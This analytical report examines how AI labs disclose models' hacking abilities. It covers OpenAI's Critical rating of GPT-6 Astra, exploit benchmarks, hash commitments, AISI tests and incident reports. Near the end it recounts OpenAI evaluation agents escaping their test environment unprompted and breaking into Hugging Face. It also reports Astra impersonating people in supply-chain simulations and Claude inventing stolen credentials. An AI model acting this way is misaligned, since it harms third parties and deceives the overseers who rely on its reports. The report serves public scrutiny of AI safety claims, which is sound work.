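A threshold lets a lab report a dangerous finding without giving the details. Suppose a model breaks into a fully updated browser during testing. If the lab explains how, attackers can copy the method, and if it names the browser, they know where to search. The lab can avoid both risks by saying only that the model is Critical, which still warns defenders that it has seen something serious. Outsiders can also look up what the lab promised to do at that level.

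A one-word rating doesn't show which part of the definition the model met, or by how much. "Many" and "hardened" have no numerical meaning, so two careful people could rate the same results differently. OpenAI also makes the decision itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Other labs can have similar difficulties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members can find such thresholds hard to set and evaluate.

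### The warnings before Astra

OpenAI has also used its thresholds to warn people about unreleased models. In December 2025 it told Axios that it was preparing as though each new model could reach High (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). It cited a capture-the-flag exercise on which GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High for hacking.

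OpenAI's first notice about GPT-6 Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), is dated 7 August 2026. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" (6 August) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. The notice repeated the definition of Critical and listed new precautions, including isolated test environments and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. It gave no scores or examples, so the public learned of the conclusion within a day but could not check it. OpenAI had not finished testing, and its statement was weaker than a claim that the model had Critical ability.

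On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the warning with a statement that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It also described some evidence for the first time. Astra had scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. In a newer version of that test, it had discovered two zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. It had also broken into a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model and its system card two days later.

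These notices don't make clear whether OpenAI kept to its own rules. The 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August OpenAI announced a narrower pause, covering only internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. It also held back some large training runs for future versions of the model, and restarted the main one on 28 August. By 1 September it had concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. This may well satisfy the rule, if OpenAI had specified the new standard by the time it resumed each piece of work. But the company announced the Critical rating in the same post in which it declared its safeguards sufficient, so outsiders had no chance to examine the rating first.

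### What OpenAI published in the Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists more hacking tests than Anthropic's card. OpenAI shows many of the scores only in charts, but the website noze gives the figures in *GPT-6 Astra*. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages | 100% | 78.5% |
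| ExploitBench, OpenAI's newer version | Exploit 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in various programs into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 known flaws in the code engines of browsers | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without seeing their source code (first attempt) | 88.0% | 55.9% |
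| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 pieces of software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

The two ExploitBench results show why readers should look beyond the best score. OpenAI warned that Astra's 100% might be inflated because the model had probably seen some old vulnerabilities in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one, and succeeded with that. Its score was much lower on newer flaws. The drop can't be attributed to memorisation alone, since the newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI reports a different measure for them. Still, the newer test is better evidence of what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100% among the model's achievements in a paragraph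 that does not mention the possible inflation.

The strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from OpenAI's own security experts, who set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI disclosed the flaws to the maintainers but did not publish the names of the products, their configurations or how the exploits worked.

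These details are more useful than the 1 September announcement, which did not mention the weaker copy of the browser. The two accounts also differ slightly on how Astra gained control of the operating system. According to the announcement, it combined several vulnerabilities, whereas the card reports that it found several but needed only one to complete the exploit. The difference hardly affects the rating, but nobody outside OpenAI can resolve it while the details of the exploit are secret.

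It is less clear that Astra fully met the definition. The company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reported zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test. OpenAI's experts succeeded against hardened software, but they describe only two products, and the definition requires "many" critical systems. I think the rating was reasonable as a precaution, because these tests show the least a model can do and a determined attacker would spend longer. The evidence in the card would also have allowed a lower rating. A lab has mixed incentives, because a "Critical" rating obliges it to take expensive precautions but also advertises the model to security customers.

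OpenAI's summary for general readers, the only version most people will see, makes the rating sound firmer. It explains Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", leaving out "of all severity levels" and the requirement that the systems be critical ones.

Launch announcements can also leave out inconvenient results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention some independent tests described in the system card. In these simulations, Astra attacked open-source maintainers and created fake identities. An outside reader noticed the difference between the card and the announcement, which is a good argument for publishing cards.

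OpenAI has revised the card several times. On 9 September it clarified the chapter on alignment, and on 22 September it corrected some medical test scores and added information about two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it added an appendix on a new product. As of 20 October, none of the listed changes concerned the cyber chapter. A lab could use such revisions to name the affected products once their users have installed the patches, and could easily promise this in the original card. Outsiders could then check old claims at little risk.

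### Google's cards and framework

Google's latest comparable document is the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026). Its cyber chapter is seven pages long, like Anthropic's, but is organised differently. It has separate parts on how attackers might use the model, whether the model reaches Google's threshold, how hard the testers tried to draw out its full ability, and what independent testers did. Anthropic's chapter has no separate account of how attackers might use Mythos Preview. Google reports the tests of its safeguards against hacking in another chapter. This order, from behaviour to safeguards, is close to the one that *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* recommends.

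Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines one or more thresholds, called *Critical Capability Levels*, for each kind of risk. Google and OpenAI use "critical" differently. Google DeepMind explained in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that its work on cyber risk focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, while OpenAI asks mainly what a model can do without human help. A model that makes attacks much cheaper for skilled people but can't attack a hardened system alone might therefore be critical by Google's standard but not by OpenAI's.

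Google can also signal that a model is approaching a threshold. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, says Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached Google's "alert threshold" for hacking but not the critical level. In April 2026 Google added *Tracked Capability Levels*. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these prompt an assessment once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The Argon report has assessments at this lower level for weapons and for loss of control, but its cyber chapter lists only a critical-level assessment. Reporting an intermediate level gives readers more information than a yes or no, and it gives defenders some notice without revealing technical detail.

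When Google launched Argon, it publicised a critical vulnerability the model had found in software used by hospitals worldwide, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. A single striking example draws attention to the danger but can't show how often the model succeeds.

Google's reporting may leave out its specialised hacking models. In 2025 Fortune reported criticism of Google's short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had promised a fuller safety report once per "model family", and one critic worried that versions adapted for purposes such as cybersecurity would get no separate results, although they can behave quite differently from the original. Google has since released such versions, including 3.5 Flash Cyber and 3.8 Flash Cyber. In November 2026 its index of cards listed the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash but neither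 Cyber model, though the ordinary cards may cover them.

### Saturated tests

Once a model solves every task in a test, the test is *saturated*, and the score no longer shows how much better the next model is. Hacking tests saturate quickly. Mythos Preview saturated Cybench in April. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test, the kind of exercise behind its December warning, because its models had become too good at it. It is fair to ask why labs fill their system cards with such scores.

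One defence of reporting saturated tests is that a perfect score still shows a minimum level of ability. A model that solves every Cybench challenge can do what these contests require, which is enough reason to be careful with it. Old tests also let readers follow progress across several models until the tests saturate. This defence works only if the lab says that the test is saturated and reports harder ones too, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did.

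In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that no public exploit benchmark in April was difficult enough for Mythos Preview. Earlier tests usually required a model to show that a flaw existed, for instance by crashing the program, which does not prove that an attacker could do harm with it. Two university-led benchmarks filled this gap within weeks. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, divides the writing of an exploit into 16 steps and uses a program to check each one. ExploitGym requires the model to run its own code on a target and retrieve a hidden text.

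ExploitBench and ExploitGym both separated the models clearly. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained complete control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any of them in the same setup. On ExploitGym, with a limit of two hours per task, it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (about 17%), while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. By September Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that benchmark was useful for less than four months. Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but OpenAI used a revised set of tasks with no time limit. Readers can't compare scores from different cards unless the labs ran the test in the same way.

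Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model exploited a flaw. Mythos Preview exploited one ExploitBench flaw, from 2023, by a method that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. This was the flaw that Astra failed to exploit before it fell back on one it remembered. Lee's short account of Mythos Preview's attempt reveals more about the model's skill than another percentage would.

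As models improve, labs have to test them on newer and less familiar flaws, which attackers can still use. Google DeepMind (2026) tested 3.5 Flash Cyber on unpublished Chrome vulnerabilities. All but one of the flaws in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench were zero-days. Such tests measure ability better than Cybench does, but a lab can't let outsiders repeat them until the maintainers have issued patches. When models saturate a benchmark, its scores become useless, and labs turn to evidence that readers have to take on trust.

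### Benchmarks as training targets

Publishing a good exploit benchmark could also help developers build models that are better at attacking. Many developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. This requires tasks and an automatic way to check the answers, and an exploit benchmark provides both. ExploitBench might be especially useful because it gives credit for partial progress, so a weak model can learn from attempts that fail.

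Cheng and colleagues do not discuss this risk. They argue for more high-quality public benchmarks that cover more kinds of software and more stages of an attack, because misjudging a model does more harm as models improve. They also released the tasks and testing software for SCONE-bench, an Anthropic benchmark in which models steal simulated money from *smart contracts*, programs that control funds on a blockchain. On the benchmark's 12 most recent cases, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model.

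Developers train models on security tasks. Axios reported that Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3. Google partly credits rigorous cybersecurity training for Gemini 3.8 Flash's gains in coding and reasoning, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. I know of no evidence that either company used these benchmarks.

The added danger is probably modest. The flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym all have patches, and their descriptions were already public. A company able to train a leading model can collect thousands of similar flaws itself and write its own checking software. Twelve smart contracts, or 41 browser flaws, are also very few to train on. Developers are more likely to train on ExploitGym, which has nearly 900 tasks, and a ready-made set would save the most work for smaller developers who want to adapt an open-weight model. But public benchmarks also let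 universities and governments check labs' claims about their models, which they can't do with a private test.

Training on a benchmark would also make it less reliable, because a model's score could rise without a matching rise in its general ability. Labs could reduce both problems by publishing the design of a test and a few examples while keeping most of the tasks secret. SRE-Bench does something similar by using privately developed programs. Readers then have to trust whoever holds the tasks, so the holder should preferably not be the lab whose model is being tested. FrontierCyber belongs to Irregular, which published its own account of the Astra results, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that readers can compare with OpenAI's card. They can't make that comparison for Mythos Preview, whose testers are unnamed.

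## Proving a claim while the details stay secret

In April 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all still unpatched. Anthropic had to keep the details secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the flaws were serious or even existed. OpenAI has the same difficulty with the hundreds of previously unknown Linux flaws it says GPT-6 Cyber found.

Anthropic has tried to let others check its claim without helping attackers. It published codes that commit it to the exact wording of its secret reports, and it paid security firms to review some of the findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model.

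### How a hash commitment works

A *hash function* is a public procedure that turns any document into a short code of fixed length. The same document always gives the same code, and even a small change to the document gives a completely different one. SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, produces a 56-character code.

Suppose Ada writes "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" on Monday. On Friday, she wants to prove that she wrote it on Monday, without having shown it to anyone in between.

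1. On Monday she runs the sentence through SHA-3-224 on her own computer. The code begins d15dadce.
2. She publishes the whole code, but not the sentence, where other people can see and save it.
3. On Friday she publishes the sentence.
4. Anyone who doubts her runs the sentence through the same function and compares the result with Monday's code.

If Ada had added a full stop since Monday, the new code would begin 2d070890, and everyone would know that she had changed something.

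The method relies on two properties of the function. First, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the document, so Monday's code doesn't reveal Ada's sentence. Second, nobody, including Ada, can feasibly find two documents with the same code, so she can't swap in a different sentence on Friday. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, a number with 34 digits. Ada's sentence is so famous that someone could guess it and test the guess against the code, but a long report full of technical detail is much harder to guess.

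By Friday Ada has proved that the sentence existed on Monday and that she has not altered it, but not that it is true. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic concede in a footnote that their sealed files "could be empty". Even an opened commitment doesn't show that a flaw is real or severe, or which model found it. It also doesn't show that the flaw is typical of the rest, since the lab chose what to seal. A dishonest forecaster could seal one prediction for every possible result and later open only the correct one. To rule out this trick, readers need to know how many documents a lab has sealed and what happened to each.

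### The codes in the April post

Anthropic's technical post claimed thousands of flaws but contained only 15 codes, seven for written reports and eight for exploits. They covered attacks on web browsers and operating systems, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, weaknesses in cryptography libraries, and the flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each code with a link to the document once private disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw. They did not give the reporting dates, so outsiders can't work out each exact deadline. For any flaw reported by the day of the post, the deadline was no later than 20 August.

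On 17 July, all 15 codes were still listed without links to the documents. This broke no deadline for flaws reported after early March. But one of the cryptography reports concerned a flaw that had become public on the morning of the announcement, and 101 days later Anthropic had still not opened the code for that report. Some delay after a patch is reasonable because users need time to install it. It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any of the April codes since July, or whether the documents matched them.

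Anthropic's later disclosures don't settle this, because it now uses a different hash function, SHA-3-512, and a different form of document. The same flaw would have a new code that nobody could compare with the old one. For example, Anthropic has since published a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, thanked Anthropic in an advisory for reporting it. The flaw resembles the one Anthropic described in April, but only the original sealed document could show that they are the same.

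### The public ledger

Anthropic has since set up a public ledger that lists a code for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, according to its accompanying dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reveals each finding in stages.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The code and the date of the commitment |
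| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, usually with the report and the sealed document |

The sealed document describes the flaw, where it is and how to reproduce it. It can also contain a separate hash of the exploit, which commits Anthropic to the exploit without revealing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how a reader can download the document, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

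Readers can do this for a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* provides the report, the fix and the sealed document. Claude and an outside firm both rated the flaw high, but wolfSSL's maintainers rated it low. Claude's rating is part of the sealed document, so Anthropic can't quietly lower it to match the maintainers'. But Anthropic made the commitment on 17 May, seven weeks after reporting the flaw, so the code can't prove what Anthropic knew in March.

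Readers can't yet check the code for a more serious flaw in the same library. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* gives 26 March as the date of both the commitment and the report to the maintainers. Anthropic published its analysis on 2 June, but on 1 December it was still withholding the sealed document because the document refers to other flaws that are still secret. The flaw was almost certainly real, since the maintainers rated it critical and released a patch on 8 April, which is better evidence than a matching code would be.

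The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic states that a commitment date can be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. A code proves only that the document existed by the time outsiders could see the code, so anyone who wants independent proof of the date has to find the code in an older saved copy of the ledger.

When Anthropic withdraws a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn but always keeps the code and date, which partly guards against the forecaster's trick. It may withdraw a finding because the finding was wrong, because someone already knew about the flaw, or because an edit to the document produced a new code. Readers learn the reason only if Anthropic had already revealed the finding. Otherwise they see only the code and date, so they can count these withdrawals but can't tell corrected typing errors from false alarms.

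The number of entries also does not equal the number of flaws. Three of Anthropic's published totals were lower on 2 November than a month earlier, mainly because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

### Paid reviewers

Hash commitments don't prove that the flaws are real, so Anthropic pays six security firms to check some of them. The firms try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer if it is real. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 6,009, or 94%.

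Anthropic's count of 6,009 confirmed findings includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to repair, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. The depth of the checks also varies. Claude and the outside firm both rated the flaw in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* high, although the report describes it as "not yet dynamically reproduced", meaning that nobody had triggered it by running the software. The maintainers accepted it as a flaw but rated it medium.

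Readers also can't apply the 94% to everything Claude found, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of 37,966 candidates and Anthropic prioritizes the more severe ones. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review and warns that some may be false alarms.

The firms' severity ratings exactly matched Claude's for 89% of the 198 reports in April's sample. By November the sample had grown to 1,868 findings, and the exact match rate was 88.0%. In 97.9% of cases the two ratings were within one level of each other. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the April result was due to chance, but agreement was much lower for the findings that attract the most attention.

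| Claude's rating | Findings | Same rating from the firm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 27 | 79% |

When a firm disagreed with a critical rating, it usually chose "high", which is still serious. Anthropic explains that the firms consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude does not have. Even so, the table weakens Anthropic's April estimate of over a thousand more critical flaws. At the November rate, the firms would confirm only about 560 of every thousand flaws that Claude called critical. The overall agreement of 88% is also less impressive than it looks, because the firms rated 65% of the findings high, and a model that rated every flaw high would have agreed with them that often.

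The firms work for Anthropic, which gives them some reason to please it. They also have reputations to protect among the maintainers who read their reports. A maintainer who writes a patch has no such tie to Anthropic. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than its reviewers' confirmations, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws by then.

### The UK government's test

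The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested the model on the institute's own tasks, so it did not need to see any of Anthropic's secret flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a two-part test. One part was a set of capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty, with results averaged over five runs. On the two harder levels, each run could use up to 50 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview scored 73% at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

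Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore also ran Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

The model failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial site, but it got stuck in the site's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment. AISI also noted that the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. However, the testers told the model to attack and gave it access to an undefended network, so AISI's conclusion covers only small, weakly defended networks that an attacker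 has already entered.

The results also depended on which version of the model the AI Security Institute (AISI) had. AISI later reported that a newer version had completed both simulations. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on Cooling Tower, according to AISI figures quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could partly be luck, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

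AISI's test gives outsiders good reason to believe that the model is unusually skilled at hacking. Willison (2026) went further in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* and wrote that the test backed up Anthropic's claims about how well the model identifies vulnerabilities. The test supports those claims only indirectly, because AISI built the networks itself and knew they were vulnerable. A model might do well on them and still find few flaws in software that experts have examined for years. The test also can't show how many flaws Anthropic holds.

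### The marketing charge

A company can benefit from making a frightening claim that nobody can check, because the claim makes its product seem powerful and restricting access makes it seem more valuable. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported in April that some critics saw the restrictions as mainly marketing, while others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Critics also recalled OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The Decoder called all this speculation and thought AISI's results at least partly supported Anthropic's decision to restrict access.

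In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the blog flyingpenguin complained that the seven pages on hacking in the model's system card contain no CVE numbers, so readers could not look up any of the flaws. In June, the blog's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) calculated that people had verified only 1,752 of 23,019 reported vulnerabilities, less than 8%, and that there was evidence of fixes for only 75.

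Researchers who looked for public records also found few at first. Anthropic had not published a full list of its findings, so the security company VulnCheck searched for them in the CVE catalogue. It found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one named Project Glasswing.

These criticisms were fair at the time. In April, Anthropic supported a claim of thousands of serious flaws with 15 sealed documents and 198 reviewed reports. But public records would have been scarce even if the claim was true, because most of the flaws were unpatched. By November, authorities had assigned 230 CVE numbers to findings in the ledger, and many maintainers had published advisories. It is now hard to argue that Anthropic invented the flaws, although most of the candidates remain unreviewed.

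The critics' other argument was that the flaws are real but did not take a special model to find. The evidence on this point is less favourable to Anthropic. One of the main examples in the April post was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, detecting such a flaw is now routine, and Opus 4.6 could reproduce the exploit in four hours. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that an outside company had exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6, but replied that Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance and Mythos Preview had not.

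Official credits don't resolve such disputes. The advisory for the FreeBSD flaw credited "Claude" without naming the model, and flyingpenguin added an update after Carlini confirmed that it was Mythos Preview. The FreeBSD Project's *Kernel use-after-free bug in the TIOCNOTTY handler* (2026) confirmed another of Anthropic's findings in April and again credited only "Claude".

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To compare models' skill at exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing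 exploits.

It was much less sure about finding flaws. Mozilla, one of the partners with access, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, and newly recorded serious vulnerabilities among 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. People who search much harder will find more flaws even if their tool is no better, so the increase can't show how much of it was due to the model.

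Attempts to find the same flaws with other tools address this question more directly. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, recognising a flaw after someone has published its location is much easier than finding it in a large program.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which would save human reviewers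 time.

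## Reporting attacks that a model carried out or assisted

An *incident report* is an account of a real attack in which criminals used a model or the model acted without anyone telling it to. Such an attack shows how well the model does against a real target. A test leaves that uncertain because the lab or an outside tester chooses the target.

An incident is imperfect evidence of a model's ability because it wasn't designed as an experiment. It can't be repeated, and it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the skill and software of the people using it. Incident reports also have readers that system cards don't. The victim needs to know what the intruder took, and other organisations need to find out whether the same intruder has reached them.

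### Indicators of compromise

To find out, they look for *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let others detect the same attacker. An indicator may be the network address of a computer the attacker controlled, a web domain the attacker registered, or the name of a malicious app. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that an organisation attacked with the same tools from the same computers can infer that it is a victim of the same campaign.

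Attackers also read these reports, and if they find their own addresses in one, they learn what investigators have seen and can switch to new addresses. Publication can also harm bystanders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of misuse, describes criminals who ran attacks through AI accounts stolen from the company's customers. The activity appeared to come from the accounts' real owners, so an investigator who published such traces too quickly might accuse a victim.

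Indicators also go out of date. The September report describes a group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, that had AI agents check whether security products recognised its tools and rebuild any that were recognised. Descriptions of an attacker's methods usually stay useful for longer, because developing a new method takes more work than switching to a new address. Anthropic has also published information about methods, matching 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a long-established catalogue.

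### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise in its most widely discussed incident report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It concluded with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, made up of technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days, it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November.

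Anthropic's main claim was that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The company also reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. This admission makes the report more credible because it reflects poorly on the model.

Besides the indicators, Anthropic withheld the victims' names and much of its evidence about who the attackers were. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, described some of that evidence in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its members mostly worked office hours and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had more evidence that it could not reveal.

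Security specialists objected mainly to the missing indicators. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could detect the standard techniques it described. The Stack quoted a consultant who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted it to share prompts, code samples and failures so that defenders could learn from them.

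Klein replied that Anthropic had chosen not to publish the indicators, but had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. This protected the organisations with agreements without alerting the attackers, but did nothing for organisations without them. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it could not notify victims the group had attacked by other means. Those victims had the most to gain from a public list.

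Such a list would also have been of limited use, given Beaumont's point about standard techniques. Anthropic acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Many legitimate testers use the same tools, so traces of them would have been weak evidence of an attack. The attackers' addresses and domains would have been more useful.

By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing more detail. Several case studies in that month's report list indicators such as network addresses, domains and app names. Anthropic also linked the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a name already used in public reporting, so defenders could connect the case to what they already knew. In 2025 it had identified the Chinese group only by its own label, GTG-1002. According to WDBO, the September report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which is part of what Easterly had asked for.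 But some of the indicators were old. Anthropic had observed one of the addresses in April, and an attacker could easily have abandoned it by September.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models attacked another company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Without being told to, agents (copies of the models working independently with software tools) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, mostly between 11 and 13 July.

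| Date in 2026 | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw that agents had exploited in its product Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that an unknown AI agent had broken in, and said it had informed law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible |
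| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI named Artifactory publicly and disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report, and METR published a separate one |

The first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company advised users to replace their access tokens and said it did not know which model was behind the attack. It had tried to analyse the intruder's actions with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

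OpenAI handled the software flaw faster than it handled the incident. It opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. The normal routine for a vulnerability worked, but OpenAI had no equally clear routine for agents that behave like intruders. In late May, a team had noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the agents reached Hugging Face within days.

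In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) outlined the attack, named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a second, unnamed model. Critics wanted much more detail. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted the industry to learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive called for the release of the details so that others could study them. Late in July, Hugging Face published a technical account, which filled 23 pages when Fortune (2026) printed it. OpenAI, which had contributed to that document, added seven bullet points to its own post.

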